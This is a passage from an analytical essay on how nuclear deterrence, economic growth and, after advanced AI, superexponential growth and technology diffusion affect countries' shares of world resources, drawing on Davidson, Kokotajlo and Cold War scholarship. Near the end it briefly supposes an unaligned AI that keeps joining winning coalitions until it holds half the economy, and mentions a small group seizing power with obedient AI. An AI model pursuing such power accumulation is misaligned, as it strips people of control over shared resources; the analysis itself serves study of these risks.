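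North Vietnam's victory in 1975 benefited its main backers, the Soviet Union and China, less than it first seemed it would. The Soviet Union obtained the use of Cam Ranh Bay, a large naval base that the Americans had built up, but Vietnam also needed Soviet aid, which reached more than $1 billion a year in the 1980s. Vietnam became hostile to China, and the two countries fought a short war in 1979. Vietnam began market reforms in 1986 and established diplomatic relations with the United States in 1995. The United States later became its largest export market. The communist government has lasted, but Moscow lost its special position in the country when the Soviet Union collapsed.

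Angola was a more durable success for the side the Soviet Union backed. When Portugal gave up the colony in 1975, three movements were fighting to control it. The CIA spent about $32 million supporting two of them, and South Africa sent troops. Cuba sent about 36,000 soldiers with Soviet weapons to help the third, the MPLA. The MPLA won the capital, and the US Congress cut off aid to its opponents. The US resumed support for the rebel movement UNITA in 1986, and the civil war continued until 2002, but the MPLA was still governing Angola fifty years after independence.

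Despite this victory, much of Angola's wealth never went to the Soviet side. The American company Gulf Oil, and later Chevron, continued to pump oil in the province of Cabinda, where Cuban troops helped protect the installations from US-backed rebels. The United States was also a major buyer of Angolan oil. The oil revenue helped the government pay for Soviet weapons and Cuban soldiers, so the Soviet Union and Cuba also benefited economically. The MPLA abandoned Marxism–Leninism in 1990, and the United States recognized its government in 1993.

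This competition also included attempts to change foreign governments. *Covert Regime Change* (2018), by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, counts 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts between 1947 and 1989. About 40% of the covert attempts brought a US-backed government to power. Some operations aimed to take a country away from the rival bloc, while others aimed to keep a country in the American sphere of influence. Frequent intervention could therefore help preserve the existing division between the blocs.

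The two superpowers also intervened in elections, openly or secretly. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 81 such interventions by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia between 1946 and 2000. These totals don't measure the net change in influence, because some interventions cancelled each other out and a friendly government could lose the next election.

Some interventions did redirect money. In *Commercial Imperialism?* (2013), the economist Daniel Berger and colleagues found that countries bought considerably more American goods after CIA interventions, but their exports to the United States did not change. The increase was concentrated in industries where American firms were relatively uncompetitive, and foreign governments made many of the purchases. This suggests that the increase came from political influence rather than better products or cheaper trade.

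A British company controlled Iran's oil industry until Iran nationalized it in 1951. American and British intelligence supported a coup there in 1953, and a 1954 agreement gave American companies 40% of the consortium that would run the industry. They lost this share after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Covert action had therefore shifted control of a major resource for about 25 years, but the commercial loser was mostly Britain, an American ally, rather than the Soviet Union.

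### Ukraine

Ukraine is the most important recent test because the land at stake is much larger than in Kargil or Ladakh. However, only Russia is a nuclear power, since Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s. Ukraine also had no nuclear ally committed to defending it when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Mutual deterrence existed between Russia and NATO, whose members armed Ukraine but did not send their armies to fight. Park's extended version of the paradox covers conflicts like this, in which a non-nuclear state is fighting and nuclear powers are involved indirectly.

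The paradox seems to fit the war in Ukraine. Russia could invade because it expected its nuclear weapons to keep NATO out, and NATO could arm Ukraine because it expected its own nuclear weapons to deter a Russian attack on its members. Bailo and Goldsmith discuss a version of this argument by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who saw it as a reason to hope the war would stay limited. Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson used the same paradox to warn that the war could grow into a wider conventional conflict.

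Bailo and Goldsmith think that a theory that supports both conclusions is too vague to guide policy. Kydd's reassurance depends on nuclear powers not fighting each other directly, but in Kargil, his main example, they did. Bailo and Goldsmith also argue that ordinary nuclear deterrence is enough to explain why Russia and NATO avoided a nuclear war. The stability-instability paradox also claims that confidence in the nuclear balance made Russia bolder. Testing this requires knowing whether Russia would have invaded if neither it nor the United States had nuclear weapons. Based on conventional strength alone, they expect the weaker side to be cautious, and in June 2022 they thought Russia was being careful not to widen the war.

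Their criticism is strongest as a warning against inferring Russia's motives from its actions. Russia had attacked weaker neighbors that NATO was not committed to defend, which a state might do whether or not it had nuclear weapons. But whether the weapons encouraged the invasion matters less for the division of resources. Russia and NATO deterred each other from direct war, but that did not keep Ukraine from losing territory.

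By the end of 2025, Russia held roughly a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea, or about 0.08% of the world's land. Ukraine's output in 2021 was about $200 billion. If the occupied fifth had produced a fifth of that, it would have accounted for about 0.04% of world output. The war has since destroyed many of the area's cities and factories.

In early 2024, American officials estimated that Russia had spent up to $211 billion on the war in Ukraine, and by mid-2025 Western estimates put its dead and wounded at around a million. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia's opponents also spent heavily. The Kiel Institute, a German research organization, counted about €267 billion in aid to Ukraine during the first three years. Countries that did not pay for the war may have gained relative to both sides without taking anything from either.

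The war also shifted alignments against Russia. NATO gained Finland in 2023 and Sweden in 2024 without seizing any territory. Their combined economic output was more than four times that of prewar Ukraine.

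## Economic growth behind a stable deterrent in the Cold War

During the Cold War, unequal growth shifted shares of world output by several percentage points, while the line between the armies in Europe did not move. By comparison, the land that Russia occupied in Ukraine produced only a tiny share of world output before the occupation.

### Shares of world output

The economist Angus Maddison estimated countries' output over the very long run, and the Maddison Project continues his work. The estimates used here are in 1990 "international dollars", which adjust for inflation and for purchasing power parity, the amount of local currency needed to buy what one US dollar would buy in the United States (Our World in Data, 2025). Dividing the country figures in *List of countries by largest historical GDP* by Maddison's world totals gives these shares.

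| | 1950 | 1973 | 1990 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.3% | 22.1% | 21.4% | 20.6% |
| Soviet Union | 9.6% | 9.4% | 7.3% | 2.2% (Russia only) |
| Japan | 3.0% | 7.8% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| West Germany | 4.0% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 3.9% (all Germany) |
| China | 4.6% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 15.1% |

Japan almost tripled its share of world output without nuclear weapons or new territory, and by 1990 its economy was larger than the Soviet Union's. The American share fell by about six points, mostly before 1973. Much of that decline reflected the recovery of allies such as Japan and West Germany, so it weakened the Western side less than the figure suggests.

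Soviet output rose from 35% of American output in 1950 to 43% in 1973, then fell to 34% in 1990. The Soviet economy grew faster than the American economy until 1973 (4.8% a year against 3.9%) and more slowly afterwards (1.6% against 3.0%). The 1950 and 1990 shares are similar because these two periods happened to offset each other, not because deterrence kept the superpowers' relative output constant.

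China's share has grown the most since then. The International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, which also use purchasing power parity, give China a little under 20% of world output and the United States about 15%. At market exchange rates, China has about 17% and the United States about 26%. Purchasing power parity is a better measure of what a country can produce and pay for at home, while market exchange rates better measure what it can buy abroad. Scholars still disagree about whether China is now a peer of the United States (Lind, 2024).

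### Growth as the contest

In February 1956, Nikita Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress that war with the capitalist powers was no longer inevitable. His policy of "peaceful coexistence" left the division of the world open to change, because he expected socialism to win by producing more. He repeatedly predicted that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per person by about 1970, and the party put this goal in its program in 1961. According to *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018), the political implication was that higher output would shift the "correlation of forces" and give the communist side the upper hand.

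American officials took Soviet economic growth seriously. One stated purpose of the CIA's economic research since 1951 had been to estimate the resources available to a future enemy, according to Noren's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. In 1959 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, warned Congress that the gap between the two economies would be dangerously narrow by 1970 if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9% a year. In the first presidential debate of 1960, John F. Kennedy put Soviet output at 44% of American output and said he did not want to see it reach 60% or 90%. If the Soviet economy had grown at 7% a year from then on and the American economy at 2.8%, its average in Eisenhower's second term, the two would have been equal in about 20 years.

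American growth doubled to 5.7% a year in the four years after Kennedy took office. In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had dropped below 2.5% in 1962 and 1963, partly because of bad harvests. President Johnson thought the finding important enough to send a delegation to brief the NATO allies. Soviet growth then recovered somewhat. The CIA estimated in 1984 that Soviet output had been 58% of American output in 1975 and had fallen to 55% by the early 1980s.

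After the Soviet collapse, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of having estimated the Soviet economy at three times its real size. Trachtenberg thinks the agency's figures were probably too high, but by much less than that. He also shows that CIA analysts and academic economists had recognized the Soviet slowdown by the mid-1960s. Maddison's ratio for 1973 is well below the CIA's for 1975, but both series show the Soviet Union losing ground after the mid-1970s.

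Economists who studied the slowdown traced it to the Soviet Union's having grown largely by adding workers and machines. Once the workforce grew slowly, the stock of capital had to grow faster than output. Suppose capital is worth two years' output and grows 8% a year, while output grows 5%. Adding to the stock takes 16% of output in the first year. Ten years later, capital is worth about 2.65 years' output, and the same rate of expansion takes 21%. The Harvard economist Abram Bergson concluded that the Soviet Union could not keep this up without reducing consumption's share of output, so it would have to become more productive. But a 1967 CIA study found that productivity growth had fallen from 2.8% a year in the late 1950s to 0.6% in the early 1960s.

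Many of these economists thought the remedy was to decentralize the economy and make more use of markets, but the party's power rested partly on central control. The CIA economist Rush Greenslade wrote in 1966 that the causes of the slowdown and the party's reason for existing were "rooted equally deep in the system."

Soviet leaders could see how their rivals were growing, but if they copied them, they might have lost the power they were competing to extend. This is a practical problem for the strategy-stealing argument. It doesn't arise in Taylor's proof, because a team there can use the minority's policy and remain the same team. The problem could be overcome, since China's Communist Party began introducing markets in 1978 and stayed in power.

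### The Soviet collapse

In 1989, communist governments lost power across Eastern Europe. East Germany joined West Germany, and therefore NATO, in October 1990, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991. By the end of that year, the fifteen Soviet republics were separate states. Russia had about three-quarters of the Soviet Union's territory, half its population and, on Maddison's figures for 1990, just under 60% of its output.

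The Soviet Union still had a nuclear arsenal that nobody had found a way to disarm. No foreign army exploited the turmoil, which is what a deterrent is supposed to ensure. But the losses came from elections, demonstrations and declarations of independence such as Lithuania's, and the Soviet Union could not prevent these by threatening to destroy American cities.

Macroscan's *A Long View of Global GDP Growth* (2008), which reproduces Maddison's figures, gives the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe 13.1% of world output in 1950 and 12.8% in 1973. By 1998 the region's share was 5.4%, a change far larger than any land grab of the nuclear age. Some of this was a transfer of influence, as Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. Much of it was a fall in production during the 1990s, which reduced the region's share without transferring its factories to other countries.

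One case can refute the claim that a secure deterrent guarantees a state its share, but we cannot infer from it how often such losses occur or how large they might become under other conditions. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one throughout the Cold War, so the period contains no example of the outcome that would most trouble Christiano, a small side overtaking a much larger one. The superpowers' growth rates differed by only about a percentage point, and at that pace such a reversal would take centuries.

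### Decline, ideas and domestic politics

Scholars disagree about the extent to which slower growth caused the Soviet retreat. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) argues that relative decline was a major cause. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. A similar gap alarmed Britain when Germany was catching up before the First World War.

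A one-point gap in annual growth shrinks the slower economy relative to the faster one by only about a tenth in ten years. Brooks and Wohlforth give several reasons why the Soviet Union was unusually sensitive to such a gap. It was challenging a richer rival and could hope to succeed only while it was catching up. Because there were only two superpowers, any relative loss benefited its one main opponent. It was also falling behind in technology, producing 51,000 personal computers in 1987 while the United States produced nearly 8.7 million. By then Western and Japanese companies were sharing research and spreading production across borders, and the Soviet bloc was cut off from these networks.

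The Soviet Union's allies had also become expensive. Moscow sent them energy and raw materials in return for goods that were often too poorly made to sell elsewhere, and in the early 1980s it lent heavily to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria. Losing its allies reduced Moscow's influence much more than it reduced the resources Moscow could use.

The timing of Soviet decisions gives this account some support. Leonid Brezhnev's Politburo had already ruled out sending troops into Poland in 1980–81. Gorbachev at first planned higher military spending and escalated the war in Afghanistan, apparently expecting faster growth to pay for both. He told the Politburo in October 1986 that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities." By 1988 it was clear that the faster growth was not coming. In December of that year, he announced a unilateral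 cut of half a million troops.

Other scholars emphasize ideas. They point out that a declining state can also harden its position, so decline does not determine its response. In their accounts, Gorbachev and his advisers learned from earlier failures, adopted new thinking about security from experts at home and abroad, and in some versions came to want their country to join the liberal West. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that these ideas gained influence largely because the old policy had become too costly. They note that even hard-liners who disliked the new thinking often accepted the need to cut back.

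Their argument explains the retreat from abroad better than the breakup of the Soviet Union itself. In *The Decline of Soviet Power*, Katz quotes Gorbachev's warning that ethnic tension could endanger "the destiny and integrity of our state." Gorbachev's reforms had relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, so national movements in the republics could organize and win office. Boris Yeltsin used the Russian presidency to take power from the central government, especially after hard-liners attempted a coup in August 1991. Output fell most sharply in 1990 and 1991, after the Soviet Union had lost its allies, so the economic collapse was partly a result of the political one. China was much poorer per person in 1989, but its government sent troops against protesters in Beijing and no province seceded.

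Slower growth therefore probably explains more of the loss of Eastern Europe than of the loss of the republics. Nuclear weapons may even have made the loss of Eastern Europe easier to accept. Brooks and Wohlforth note that these weapons gave the Soviet Union "a margin of safety" while it pulled back. Waltz argues that a secure deterrent reduces the need to conquer land. His point applies equally to keeping land, so deterrence may have helped the division of Europe to change.

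### The cost of military competition

Expensive deterrence can affect growth rates and therefore resource shares. Estimates of Soviet military spending vary widely. In 1989 Gorbachev announced spending equal to 8 or 9% of output. The CIA's estimate for 1980 was 15%, and the economist Clifford Gaddy estimated 20% from the defense sector's share of the workforce. Gorbachev had earlier refused to publish the real burden because, according to Brooks and Wohlforth, he feared it would make his troop cuts look absurdly small.

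A smaller economy has to devote a larger share of its output to match a larger economy's military spending. American military spending peaked at about 6% of output in the 1980s. An economy two-fifths the size would need to spend 15% to match it, and one a third the size would need to spend 18%.

Money spent on arms is not available for investment. Suppose the Soviet Union had cut its military spending from 15% of output to 6% and invested the difference. If its capital was worth three years' output, its capital stock would have grown an extra 3% a year. If each 1% of extra capital raises output by a third of 1%, economic growth would have been about one percentage point higher at first. That is most of the 1.4-point growth gap with the United States after 1973. The benefit would have faded as capital accumulated, and it would probably have been smaller than this even at the start, because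 returns on Soviet investment were already low.

The slowdown also began when the military burden seemed to be getting lighter. Trachtenberg recounts that the CIA at first blamed increased military spending. By 1970 its analysts had dropped this explanation because their figures showed military spending falling from about 15% of output during the Korean War to about 9% in the 1960s, while investment rose from 23% to 27%. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimates of the burden after finding that Soviet weapons cost much more to produce than it had assumed. The higher estimates make the burden a more plausible drag on growth throughout the period, but they do not by themselves explain why growth slowed when it did.

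Most Soviet military spending went to conventional forces, and the Soviet Union could probably have deterred an attack with far fewer nuclear weapons than it had. China kept a few hundred warheads for decades, and its economy grew quickly. The Soviet military burden was therefore mainly the cost of an arms race and a worldwide role.

### Export controls

Rivals can also slow each other's growth by refusing to trade. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris that was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed not to sell listed goods to communist countries without each other's consent. The lists included weapons, nuclear materials and civilian technology with military uses, such as advanced computers. Enforcement was imperfect. In the early 1980s, the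 Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied equipment that the Soviet Union could use to make quieter submarine propellers.

CoCom's effect on Soviet growth is hard to isolate. Its restrictions were broadest in the early 1950s, and members relaxed them in 1954 and 1958, yet the Soviet economy grew fastest in the 1950s. The embargo therefore cannot be the main reason for the later slowdown, although it may have done more harm once growth depended on electronics. The Soviet system also had trouble using the foreign technology it could obtain. The economist Joseph Berliner argued that technology spreads most effectively through people, less so through products and least through publications, but the Soviet Union relied most on publications and least on people.

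*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) argues that the two blocs traded too little to restrict each other's growth much. In its model, a weaker state decides how much to invest, and a stronger one can then claim part of what the investment produces. Suppose that investing *I* units produces 20√*I* units of output. A state that keeps everything will invest 100 units and produce 200, for a surplus of 100. If it expects to keep only half its output, it will invest 25 and produce 100, for a combined surplus of 75 across both states.

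War becomes likely in the model if this lost output is worth more than the two sides would lose by fighting. Monteiro and Debs use the argument to help explain why Japan attacked the United States in 1941. Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that this condition is very unlikely to hold. This is good for peace, but it also lets a stronger state restrict a weaker one's growth with less fear that the weaker state will fight back.

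### A rising state's room to grow

The political scientist Nuno Monteiro made a more optimistic argument about rising states in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) and defended it in Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (2015). In his view, a state without nuclear weapons had to match its rivals' armies to be sure of surviving. A state with a secure nuclear deterrent no longer has to, so it can put its resources into growth. The leading state also has less reason to fight to stop a rival from growing.

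Monteiro used this to explain why China had not tried to match American military power around the world, although its economy was already larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy had ever been. He thought China would continue to hold back as long as the United States accommodated its growth and did not try to change the status quo in East Asia in America's favor. If the United States tried to contain that growth, China would see a threat to its long-term survival and arm in response.

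Monteiro expected the United States to keep its lead in conventional military power, especially in the ability to fight far from home. Keeping that lead meant accepting a smaller share of world output. A state that wanted to preserve its economic share would have to do what he warned against.

The political scientist Michael Beckley doubts that a rising state would hold back even then. In the roundtable, he argues that if nuclear deterrence is as reliable as Monteiro thinks, it also makes conventional war safer to start, as the stability–instability paradox implies. Monteiro had emphasized that China spent a steady 2% of its output on defense. Beckley replies that China's military budget still grew rapidly because its economy did, rising by 170% in a decade. The United States spent only 1% of its output on defense in the late nineteenth century, while it was pushing other great powers out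 of the Western Hemisphere.

China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since that exchange, from about 260 warheads to at least 600 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists this growth first among the geopolitical shifts working against the United States. The buildup weakens Monteiro's picture of a rising power content with a small arsenal, but it is not a clean test of his theory, because the United States had stopped simply accommodating China's growth before new Chinese missile silos came to light in 2021. By then it had already imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and restricted technology sales to Huawei.

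## Faster growth and unclaimed resources after advanced AI

During the Cold War, the Soviet economy grew faster than the American one for two decades and then more slowly, so being larger did not reliably make an economy grow faster. After advanced AI, a larger economy might grow faster because of its size. In 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output through growth alone. He called the analysis speculative and its conclusions tentative.

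### Growth that depends on size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. As long as they all grow at the same rate, their shares of total output stay the same, with or without mutual deterrence.

Davidson expects growth to speed up after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do the mental and physical work people do now. Today a country can use extra output to build machines but not workers. With AGI it could build both, and the new workers would produce more output, which could be used to build still more workers. Together with existing feedback loops, such as richer economies funding more research, this could produce superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

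His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀). No real economy could do that, so the equation can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth down.

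Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, and the larger one initially grows at 3% a year. Its output becomes infinite after 33.3 years.

| Part of the 33.3 years elapsed | Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Half | 16.7 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Nine tenths | 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 hundredths | 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

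The smaller economy never shrinks, and by the last row it has almost tripled, but its share has fallen from 40% to 2%. Most of that loss happens in the second half of the period, when it is probably too late to do much about it.

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, always 16.7 years behind. The lag makes little difference while output doubles every 23 years, but it becomes enormously important if output doubles every year. Davidson does a similar calculation for a country that starts 50% larger than its rival, or about 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival. He thinks the limits of technology might allow output to double in weeks.

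### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as if it depended only on its own output. Countries that trade can use each other's machines and inventions, so the relevant size may be that of a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He doubts that the United States could reach that point through clever trade deals, because it would bargain from a weak position: without a deal, its share would shrink toward zero.

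The United States might come to produce most of the world's output through its lead in AI. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. The same increase would give China two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and Britain started so small that 92% of output was still elsewhere at the end.

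A coalition could also start with a majority. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%. The bloc would lose its majority if Canada alone left. The majority also depends on using market exchange rates, since the bloc falls well short of half at purchasing power parity.

But no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML and many other specialized products from around the world, so a sudden end to trade would be very expensive. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It might also decouple gradually, or threaten to decouple in order to negotiate trade terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

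This answer assumes everyone loses the same share of output. If a bloc producing 60 units fell to a third of its output while the excluded countries, producing 40, fell only to half, both would have 20 and the bloc would lose its advantage. Losses depend on who makes the goods that are hardest to replace, and in chipmaking some of those producers are in small countries.

### How quickly technology spreads

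Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection about technology diffusion, the spread of techniques and products beyond their developers. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting existing technology. Davidson points out that even OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Followers who can buy a chip or a robot can also take it apart to learn how it works.

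A simple extension of his model shows why this matters. In it, each economy's growth rate depends on its own output plus a fraction of its rival's, where the fraction measures how much technology spreads. If the fraction is zero, an economy that starts with a 60% share reaches 90% after growing 16-fold. If it is one-half, the leader must grow about 680-fold to reach the same share. At nine-tenths, the leader must grow more than a quadrillion-fold, and if technology spreads completely, the shares never change. Strong but incomplete diffusion can therefore keep shares nearly constant, as long as it lasts until growth reaches physical limits.

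A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, because each sale helps foreigners learn to make the product, even though it makes the company richer and may raise national output. Davidson thinks this would take a large and unusually well-coordinated effort. He thinks it might happen if a small group seized power in the leading country and used obedient AI to run it, or if a bloc of allies extended existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

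Without such an effort, he expects technology to spread widely because AI needs factories, raw materials and manual labor, most of which are outside any one country. If an American AI showed German workers how to build robots in German factories, those robots and the robots they built would be in Germany.

Davidson measures each country's share by gross domestic product, which counts production where it takes place, regardless of who owns the capital. If American companies owned the robots in Germany, Germany could still tax them, but the owners would have much of the influence. He leaves open whether those companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital.

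Evidence from 2026 suggests that methods spread more easily than hardware. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a huge scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which requires access to the stronger model but not to its design. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

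Computing capacity has been harder to copy. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, and that gap may narrow. Still, if growth after AGI depends mainly on how many chips and robots a country has, countries' shares of resources could diverge if hardware spreads slowly, even while ideas spread freely.

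### What a lead of months is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. He made a related argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which starts from Christiano's prediction that the transition to advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that at several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. At the faster pace, a 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months, and a single project could keep its secrets for that long.

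Kokotajlo also explained how one project could stay ahead even if all its rivals combined were more inventive. A project that keeps its discoveries private can use them along with everything its rivals publish, while the rivals can use only what is public. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought an entire economy leaks many more secrets than one company does. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

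A project that keeps its innovations secret and sells nothing may run out of money. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists this among the factors that could shorten a lead, because competitors that sell their innovations can reinvest the income.

In comments on Forethought's 2025 analysis, Kokotajlo argued that even if a rival invented products 100 times faster than today, people would still take them apart at human speed, so each product would be obsolete by the time they understood it. He also argued that spying would become harder once AI systems, rather than people, held the important secrets. Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, because AI can do both and copying starts with more clues. He added that spying probably contributes little to diffusion compared with selling and publishing.

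Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo pictured one country with superintelligent AI and others with only human engineers. Davidson pictured China six months behind the United States, with Europe able to use both countries' systems. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months out of date would be hopelessly uncompetitive during a rapid burst of AI improving AI.

Davidson partly agreed. If AI advanced as quickly as in *AI 2027*, he estimated that a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that copying could then be too slow. But he expected the burst of progress to end, and followers to soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building up industry took many more years, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo, by contrast, suggested that China, or perhaps even Israel,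 could outgrow the rest of the world from a six-month lead if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

Their disagreement therefore depends heavily on how fast robots and factories can reproduce. A six-month head start gives the leader 41% more robots and factories if they double every year, but 64 times as many if they double every month.

Davidson makes a similar calculation for a single company. He puts the world's stock of productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that had $1 trillion of it, or a quarter of 1%, and doubled its capital every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. This assumes that everyone else's capital doesn't grow and no government intervenes. He at first thought capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, in which case the company would need nine years and would probably lose its monopoly on the best AI long before then. He later decided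 that the calculation should start after the burst of software progress, when the AI would be more capable. That improves the company's chances, though he still considers success unlikely.

### Ninety-nine against one

Superexponential growth should favor a side that starts with 99% of resources, if it acts as one economy. Under Davidson's equation, a bloc with 99 units grows at 99 times the percentage rate of a rival with one. Halfway to the time when its output becomes infinite, the bloc has 99.5% of the total, and at nine-tenths it has 99.9%. To keep its original 1%, the small side would need a k 99 times as high, which means being 99 times better at turning a given amount of output into growth. With a higher k than that, it would overtake the bloc.

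If the same majority consists of 99 separate economies that neither trade nor share technology, each is the same size as the rival. All 100 economies grow at the same rate, so each keeps its 1% share. Christiano used this division into equal groups to argue that humans should keep their 99%. Under this division, the majority keeps its share but loses the advantage of being larger.

The small side could also gain by joining a bloc. Davidson considers 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the remaining 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25, and the bloc could keep shrinking to 14, 8, 5, 3 and then 2. If people foresaw this, they might prefer a rule against excluding anyone.

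Davidson gives four reasons why fear of this precedent might not stop them. They might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or they might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds the other two more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could unite the bloc without giving any part of it a reason to break away, and if the bloc were a single country, its government could prevent a split.

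Suppose one of the 100 is an unaligned AI that always ends up in the winning bloc. Its share rises from 1% to about 2% after the first exclusion, 4% after the second, and 50% at the end. If it were no better than anyone else at choosing partners, it would have a 2% chance of ending with half, so its expected share would still be 1%. Superexponential growth therefore makes skill at coalition-building more valuable. If the others could agree to trade as one bloc and exclude only the AI, they would avoid this problem.

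### Dividing space

Growth on Earth will eventually reach physical limits, but less than a billionth of the Sun's energy falls on Earth. Whoever captured much of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth has now. Davidson considers two ways countries might divide that energy.

Countries might each take unclaimed resources in proportion to their economies. This would not change anyone's share at the time, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country with a technological lead has 90% of world output and would fall back to 60% once others caught up. If it took 90% of space resources during its lead, and these were worth a thousand times as much as everything on Earth, it would still have about 90% of the total after the others caught up.

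Alternatively, most of the resources might go to whoever arrived first. A country with 60% of world output might then take more than 90% of the solar system's energy. Davidson does not settle which is more likely. Other countries would have a strong reason to resist if they expected this, although the leading country might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the first to build a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of solar panels orbiting the Sun, would have an advantage over later rivals. The panels power asteroid mining, which supplies material for more panels, so the swarm grows exponentially. Four years after starting, the first mover would have about 80 times as many panels as it launched. A rival that waited until then would have to invest $40 billion to match an original investment of $500 million.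 The first mover might pass off its early work as ordinary asteroid mining. Later, it could place its panels closer to the Sun and shade those of its rivals.

Commenting on that essay, Kokotajlo agreed that a one-year gap would be decisive, but expected no country with the necessary technology to wait a year. The author replied that a country far behind on Earth could still overtake the leader with a huge investment in space or an early start. Davidson commented that Earth has so much room for growth that one side might gain a decisive advantage before space mattered. The author thought this possible but not obvious, since the first mover in space might be able to shut others out.

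When growth is exponential, a head start can make up for being small. If both sides' industries double at the same rate and each side's initial investment is proportional to its resources, a side with 1% of the resources can match one with 99% by starting 6.6 doublings earlier. That takes about 6.6 years if industry doubles every year and about 6.6 months if it doubles every month. The larger side can use the same strategy only if it begins in time.

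As with other unclaimed resources, deterrence gives a latecomer in space little protection, and it may make the loss harder to reverse. Once a country has occupied an asteroid or an orbit, it can threaten to retaliate against anyone who tries to take it, and the latecomer then has to compel it to leave.

### The treaties on Antarctica and space

Countries have agreed on rules for several large areas that nobody fully owned. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and the Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967.

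| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Forbids new claims, without recognizing or cancelling the seven existing ones | Forbids any country to claim territory |
| Weapons | Forbids military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions | Forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, and military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and planets |
| Extracting resources | A 1991 protocol forbids mining | No explicit rule |
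| Shares for each country | None | None |

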